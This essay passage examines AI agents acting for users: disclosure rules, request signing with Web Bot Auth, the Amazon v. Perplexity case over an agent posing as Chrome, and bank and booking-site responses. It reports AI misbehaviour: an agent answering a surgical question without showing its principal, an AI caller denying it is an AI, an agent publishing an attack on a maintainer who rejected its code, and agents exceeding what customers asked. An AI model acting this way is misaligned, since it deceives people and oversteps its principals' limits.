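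Disclosure also reveals something about the principal. A colleague may conclude that Nora didn't think the message worth writing herself, and a stranger may guess that she struggles with the language. Privacy groups disagree about compulsory disclosure. EPIC favours it for AI callers, while Oakland Privacy opposed California's broader bot bill. The loss of privacy seems small if the agent says only that it is an AI, since millions of people now use one for ordinary errands. It is larger if the agent must also name its principal, as the European Commission wants, because Nora might not want to give her name just to ask a fertility clinic about its prices. A rule could require agents to say they are AIs without requiring them to name their principals.

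The last objection is that people have always let secretaries and ghostwriters write for them. Participants in the ChatGPT experiment seem to have had a similar intuition. On a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 was neutral, they rated delegating to ChatGPT at 2.48 when the other side knew and 2.60 when it didn't. But they were judging a game with small stakes. The comparison with human helpers also supports only a limited exemption, because it doesn't apply to messages sent in Nora's name that she never saw.

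### Five possible rules for one exchange

Suppose again that Nora is having a tooth out on Wednesday. Her agent drafts an email asking the practice to move the operation to Friday, and she reads and approves it. The receptionist agrees and asks whether Nora has stopped taking her blood thinners. The agent finds a note in her calendar and replies, "Yes, on Monday", without showing her the question.

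| When the agent must disclose | What the receptionist learns | Cost to Nora | Cost to the receptionist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always, at the start | That an AI is involved, from the first email | The practice may insist that she phone, even though she read that email | A line to read, and perhaps a call to check the answer |
| Only when asked | Nothing unless she asks | Very little | She has to become suspicious and risk offending a patient |
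| Only when no person reviewed the message | That nobody checked the second email | She has to read each message or accept a label | She has to trust that Nora read what she approved |
| Only for consequential dealings | That an AI gave the medical answer, if the software recognises it as important | A label partway through the conversation | She bears the risk when the software misjudges |
| Never | Nothing | A greater loss of trust if the practice finds out | She may rely on an answer that Nora never gave |

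Disclosure at the start is the easiest rule to follow and enforce, and the closest to Mittelstadt's default. The label must be visible to the receptionist, since a signal that only software can read wouldn't help her. But the same label would appear on an email Nora read carefully and on one she never saw. If most of the practice's patients used agents, the receptionist would soon stop noticing it.

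Disclosure on request suits phone calls better than email. Strauss became suspicious because of the voice, but the receptionist has only a short message from a familiar address. The rule also works only if the agent answers truthfully. AnswerConnect's *AI Customer Service Fail* (2026) publicises a recording of an AI caller that kept insisting it was a real person. AnswerConnect sells the services of human receptionists, so it had a commercial reason to choose an embarrassing call. Even so, the call shows that an agent may deny being an AI.

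Labeling unreviewed messages lets the receptionist know whether Nora stands behind the answer, which is what she most needs to know. But it has the same weakness as the EU's exception for reviewed messages, since outsiders can't easily check whether Nora read them. The exemption for review would hardly ever apply to phone calls, because a person can't review each sentence before the agent says it.

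Limiting disclosure to consequential dealings is close to Mittelstadt's minimum. It would spare Nora a label on trivial messages, but software would have to identify the important ones. Moving the operation looks like routine scheduling, yet if Nora stopped her medication on Monday for an operation on Wednesday, a move to Friday would leave her without it for two more days. The label might also come too late. Luo and colleagues found that late disclosure reduced sales less than early disclosure did, which helps the seller but not a customer who wanted to know before spending time on the call.

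Disclosing nothing is best for Nora as long as nobody finds out. The experiments give her a reason to want this, but they don't show that the receptionist would agree to it, and the receptionist is the one who might prepare a patient for surgery based on a calendar note.

The best rule would combine two of these. An agent should identify itself at the start of every call and in any message its principal hasn't reviewed, and it should always answer truthfully when someone asks. Nora's first email could then go out without a label, but "Yes, on Monday" would carry one, so the receptionist would know to ring her. The main drawback is that some businesses would refuse agents' calls. If refusals were common, they would hurt disabled people most, and the rule should then also require businesses to accept calls from disabled people's agents.

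## How websites, banks and businesses recognise or refuse agents

When an agent says on the phone that it is an AI, the receptionist can't check whether that is true. A person could say the same thing, and a fraudster's software could leave it out. The disclosure still helps her decide how far to rely on the caller. An online shop may want more, such as proof of which company's agent is visiting and whom it is acting for. Computers can exchange such proof, but most websites still rely on much weaker checks.

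### Names that any software can use

Every request a browser sends to a website includes a user-agent string, a line of text naming the browser and operating system. ("User agent" is an old term for a browser, unrelated to AI.) The browser writes this line itself, and nothing checks it. Chrome's string still contains the names Mozilla and Safari, because browsers used to copy each other's names so that websites would send them complete pages. The provider of an AI agent can just as easily make it send Chrome's string.

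The user-agent string, which a program sends to identify itself to a website, is useful only when it is accurate. Many websites publish a file called robots.txt, which lists automated visitors by name and the pages each one is asked not to visit. Amazon promises that its own crawlers, programs that collect web pages, follow these files, although they may use a copy up to 30 days old. It also uses its own file to ban other companies' crawlers. Digiday reported that in 2025 Amazon added six more AI crawlers to the list, banning bots from Meta and Google among others. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) describes a later ban on "ChatGPT-User", which Amazon could list only because OpenAI had declared it as the name ChatGPT gives when it fetches live information.

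If the provider publishes the network addresses its agents use, a website can also check whether a request comes from one of them. An address is harder to fake. But this check doesn't help with an agent like OpenClaw running on Nora's own computer, which uses the same address as her browser.

### One signed request

Web Bot Auth is a proposed internet standard that replaces the unverified name with a digital signature, the technique behind payment mandates. OpenAI's 2025 ChatGPT agent already signed its requests this way. Suppose Nora's agent visits a shop to look for running shoes:

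1. Beforehand, the provider creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory on its own website.
2. The agent's browser prepares a request for the shop's page. The provider's software adds the directory's address, the key's identifier, the time, an expiry time and usually a random number.
3. The software signs these details, together with the shop's domain name, using the private key.
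4. The shop fetches the public key and checks the signature. Many shops leave this to a company that filters their traffic, such as Cloudflare.
5. The shop checks that the signature hasn't expired. If it keeps a record of the random numbers, it can also reject a copy of an earlier request.
6. The shop applies its own policy for that provider. It can let the agent in, limit how many pages it opens or refuse it.

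The shop now knows that somebody with the provider's private key recently signed a request meant for this shop. This reveals nothing about Nora, because the provider can use the same key for all its users. If the agent then signs in to her account, the shop knows whose account it is, but not whether Nora wanted shoes or a planted instruction sent the agent there.

Anyone can register a domain, publish a key and sign requests, so even when a signature is valid, the shop still has to decide whether to trust the agent's provider. Under the Trusted Agent Protocol, which Visa published with Cloudflare in October 2025, Visa makes part of that decision by approving agents, and the shop checks the signature against the keys of approved ones. The signed request also shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. The agent can add information that helps the shop match Nora to an existing customer and,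 at the checkout, details of how she will pay. She might get her loyalty points this way, but the shop could also recognise her before she has decided to buy anything.

### Proof of whom the agent acts for

None of this proves that Nora gave the agent this particular errand. South and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to prove it by extending OAuth and the related system behind "Sign in with Google" buttons. Their method uses three signed records. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token links the two and limits what the agent may do and for how long. Nora's dental practice could check that she had allowed this agent to move appointments until Friday, and refuse if it tried to open her records. That would be much safer than a browser login, but the practice's website would have to support it. The token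 would also still be valid if a planted email tricked the agent into moving the wrong appointment.

Chan and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, focus more on tracing problems afterwards. They propose an identifier for each running instance of an AI system, such as the copy of the agent working for Nora this afternoon. Suppose one user's agent floods a shop with fake orders. If the shop can recognise only the provider, it must accept the orders or block all the provider's users, which for Muse would mean millions of people. With an identifier for each instance, the shop could block that one agent and report it to the provider without learning anyone's name.

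| Method | What the business learns about the software | What it learns about Nora | How somebody could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent says it is an AI | That the caller is probably a machine | Her name, if the agent gives it | By saying or omitting the words |
| User-agent string | The name it gives | Nothing | By changing a line of text |
| Web Bot Auth | Which provider's key signed the request | Nothing, until the agent signs in as her | By stealing the private key |
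| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | The same, and that Visa approved the agent | Possibly that she is an existing customer, and how she pays | By stealing an approved agent's key |
| Delegation token | Which agent is acting | That she allowed this kind of errand, within set limits | By stealing a key or taking over her identity account |

### An AI with no known owner

An identifier can lead to a responsible person only if somebody has recorded who that person is. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used charting program Matplotlib, rejected a code change from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The project had reserved that task for human newcomers. As Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the agent then published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and speculated about his motives.

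The agent didn't hide that it was an AI, so a rule requiring it to say so would have changed nothing. Shambaugh needed to know who had set it up and could make it stop, but the agent's accounts didn't identify that person. Someone who claimed to run the agent later contacted him anonymously.

Signed requests wouldn't have helped much. The owner could have signed everything with a new key, which would have proved that the code and the blog post came from the same source without identifying it. When somebody misuses Muse, Meta can investigate their account. With self-hosted software such as OpenClaw, which this agent reportedly used, there may be no company that can do this. A website could require owners to prove their identity first, but many people who write open-source software use pseudonyms for good reasons. A less intrusive option would be for an outside service to verify the owner and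 reveal the name only under a court order.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A website also can't use signatures to recognise an agent whose provider chooses not to sign. The main lawsuit over undeclared agents concerns Comet, a browser that the AI company Perplexity released in 2025. Comet runs on the user's computer and has an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

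Before the release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter Amazon's store, and it repeated this afterwards. Perplexity chose not to use a user-agent string that would have revealed the agent and let Amazon block it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused the company of computer fraud for not disclosing when its Comet agent was shopping for a real person. The complaint, which Educated Guesswork quotes, alleges that the agent falsely identified itself as Google Chrome, although Amazon's Conditions of Use require agents to identify themselves.

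Perplexity replied that an agent has the same permissions as its user (Digital Watch, *Perplexity's Comet hits Amazon's policy wall*). By that reasoning, if Nora may look through her own Amazon orders, so may the software she has chosen. Perplexity also argued that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertising (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

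Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. A 2016 ruling seemed to favour Amazon. In that case the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform could revoke another company's access even if users had shared their passwords with that company (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). On 9 March 2026 a district judge, Maxine Chesney, ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon's store while the case continued, though she had called it a close decision. The appeals court paused her order about a week later, before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

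On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, reasoned that the customer, not Perplexity, enters Amazon's computers, using the Assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, and receiving screenshots and sending instructions doesn't amount to entering Amazon's system. Smith distinguished the 2016 case because the court there had simply assumed that the company had entered Facebook's computers. He also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for helping Perplexity break in.

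The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but customers had chosen to use it. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's.

The ruling in Perplexity's favour covers only what counts as access under these two laws, on the facts then before the court, and leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. The court adds in a footnote that Amazon can still control access through the terms its customers accept. The legal risk therefore shifts towards Nora, who accepted those terms when she opened her account.

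Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called the agent "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that conflicted with what Perplexity's own servers showed. If that statement was about how Comet reaches Amazon, the accusation could reopen the hacking claim, because the August ruling depended on those facts.

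As of 5 December 2026, no ruling on the amended complaint had been reported. The case is back in the district court, and no injunction against Comet is in force.

### Amazon and Muse

Amazon also began blocking Muse on the evening of 20 September, after Meta refused to remove the store from its agent. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating the Conditions of Use they had accepted. Amazon told reporters that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at the launch that Muse can't see passwords, but this only partly answers Amazon's claim because Muse's separate credential service does store them.

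An Amazon spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison isn't exact, because a delivery company brings its own couriers and customers, whereas Nora already has an Amazon account and would be buying directly from the store.

Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, says that Amazon fell back on its Conditions of Use because Muse had no declared name for robots.txt to ban and the hacking law was "gone". The claim about the hacking law is too strong. Comet runs on the customer's computer, but Muse's browser runs in Meta's data centres, so Meta's machines contact Amazon's directly. A court might still say that the customer is the one using Meta's machines, but the August ruling doesn't settle this.

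Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping agent and plans to block Google's and OpenAI's, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

### Restaurant tables and bank accounts

Other businesses object more to how an agent behaves than to who built it. Manic (2026), in *Businesses Treat Your AI Agent 3 Different Ways*, describes the problem as an agent doing things for a customer that the customer would not do, and notes that three businesses each responded differently in October alone.

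One difference between agents and people is how often they check a website. Nora might check three times a day whether a popular restaurant has a free table, while her agent could check every minute, or 1,440 times a day. If 1,000 people's agents did the same, the booking service would receive 1.44 million requests a day for that restaurant. Axios cites Resy's threat to delete the accounts of people who use agents as an example of how services are preparing for this. Deletion is a harsh penalty for a diner who may never have read the rule. It also falls most heavily on people whose agents identify themselves, because they are the easiest for Resy to find. A waiting list that notifies people when a table becomes free would remove most of the reason to keep checking.

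TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* cites an October Axios report that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley are trying to contain agents that enter customers' accounts and seem to do more than the customers asked. Despite the headline, there is no confirmed wave of agents emptying people's savings.

If a customer gives an agent her login, the bank cannot tell from the password which of them is using it. It has to look for indirect signs, such as a connection from a data centre or pages opened faster than a person could read them. Customers without an agent can produce the same signs, for example if they use a VPN or software that helps blind people navigate websites.

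Even a good detector could flag more people than agents. Suppose 1% of a bank's 10,000 logins come from agents, and the detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 2% of human logins. It would flag 90 agent logins and 198 human ones, so more than two-thirds of its alarms would be false. The bank should therefore respond to an alarm by asking the customer to confirm a payment rather than by locking the account.

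A bank could avoid much of this guesswork by giving agents a separate way to connect. British banks must already let regulated companies read a customer's account, if the customer agrees, using tokens that grant only limited access. A similar system could let Nora's agent check her balance without being able to move her money.

### Who benefits from identification

Identification makes it easier to stop abuse. A shop that can recognise agents can limit their requests, block one that places fake orders and tell that agent's provider what went wrong. It can also let well-behaved agents in without making them solve puzzles designed to keep bots out.

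But a shop can use the same information to protect itself from competition. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* points out that outside agents threaten Amazon's advertising business and its direct relationship with shoppers. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable shoes doesn't browse the sponsored listings. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and an experimental purchasing agent called Buy for Me. It would therefore have a commercial reason to exclude Muse even if Muse were perfectly safe, though its security concerns may also be sincere.

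Shops could also charge agents for access. *Amazon's fight with Meta* (Bishop, 2026) lists among its open questions how money will change hands between platforms and agents. A 3% fee on a $112 pair of shoes would be $3.36, which the shop could add to Nora's price or collect from her agent's provider. A fee might be fair if agents cost the shop more to serve. It would be harder to defend if the shop charged only rivals' agents, or charged Nora more because it inferred from her expensive agent that she could afford it.

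The companies that verify signatures could gain similar power. If most shops admitted only agents that Visa or Cloudflare had approved, a small provider would need their approval to compete, and someone running OpenClaw at home might have no way to get it. An open standard such as Web Bot Auth reduces this risk because any provider can publish a key, but shops may still accept only the keys of companies they know.

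Providers have little reason to identify their agents if doing so mainly gets them blocked. Perplexity's agent could keep shopping partly because Amazon couldn't easily identify it. A duty to sign requests would work better if the largest platforms also had to admit signed agents on equal terms, including agents that compete with their own. These platforms could then refuse an agent only for a specific reason, such as fraud or excessive traffic. A small restaurant should still be free to refuse agents, subject to the exception for disabled people, because Nora can easily eat somewhere else. In either case, the signature should identify the provider but leave out Nora's name until the errand requires it.
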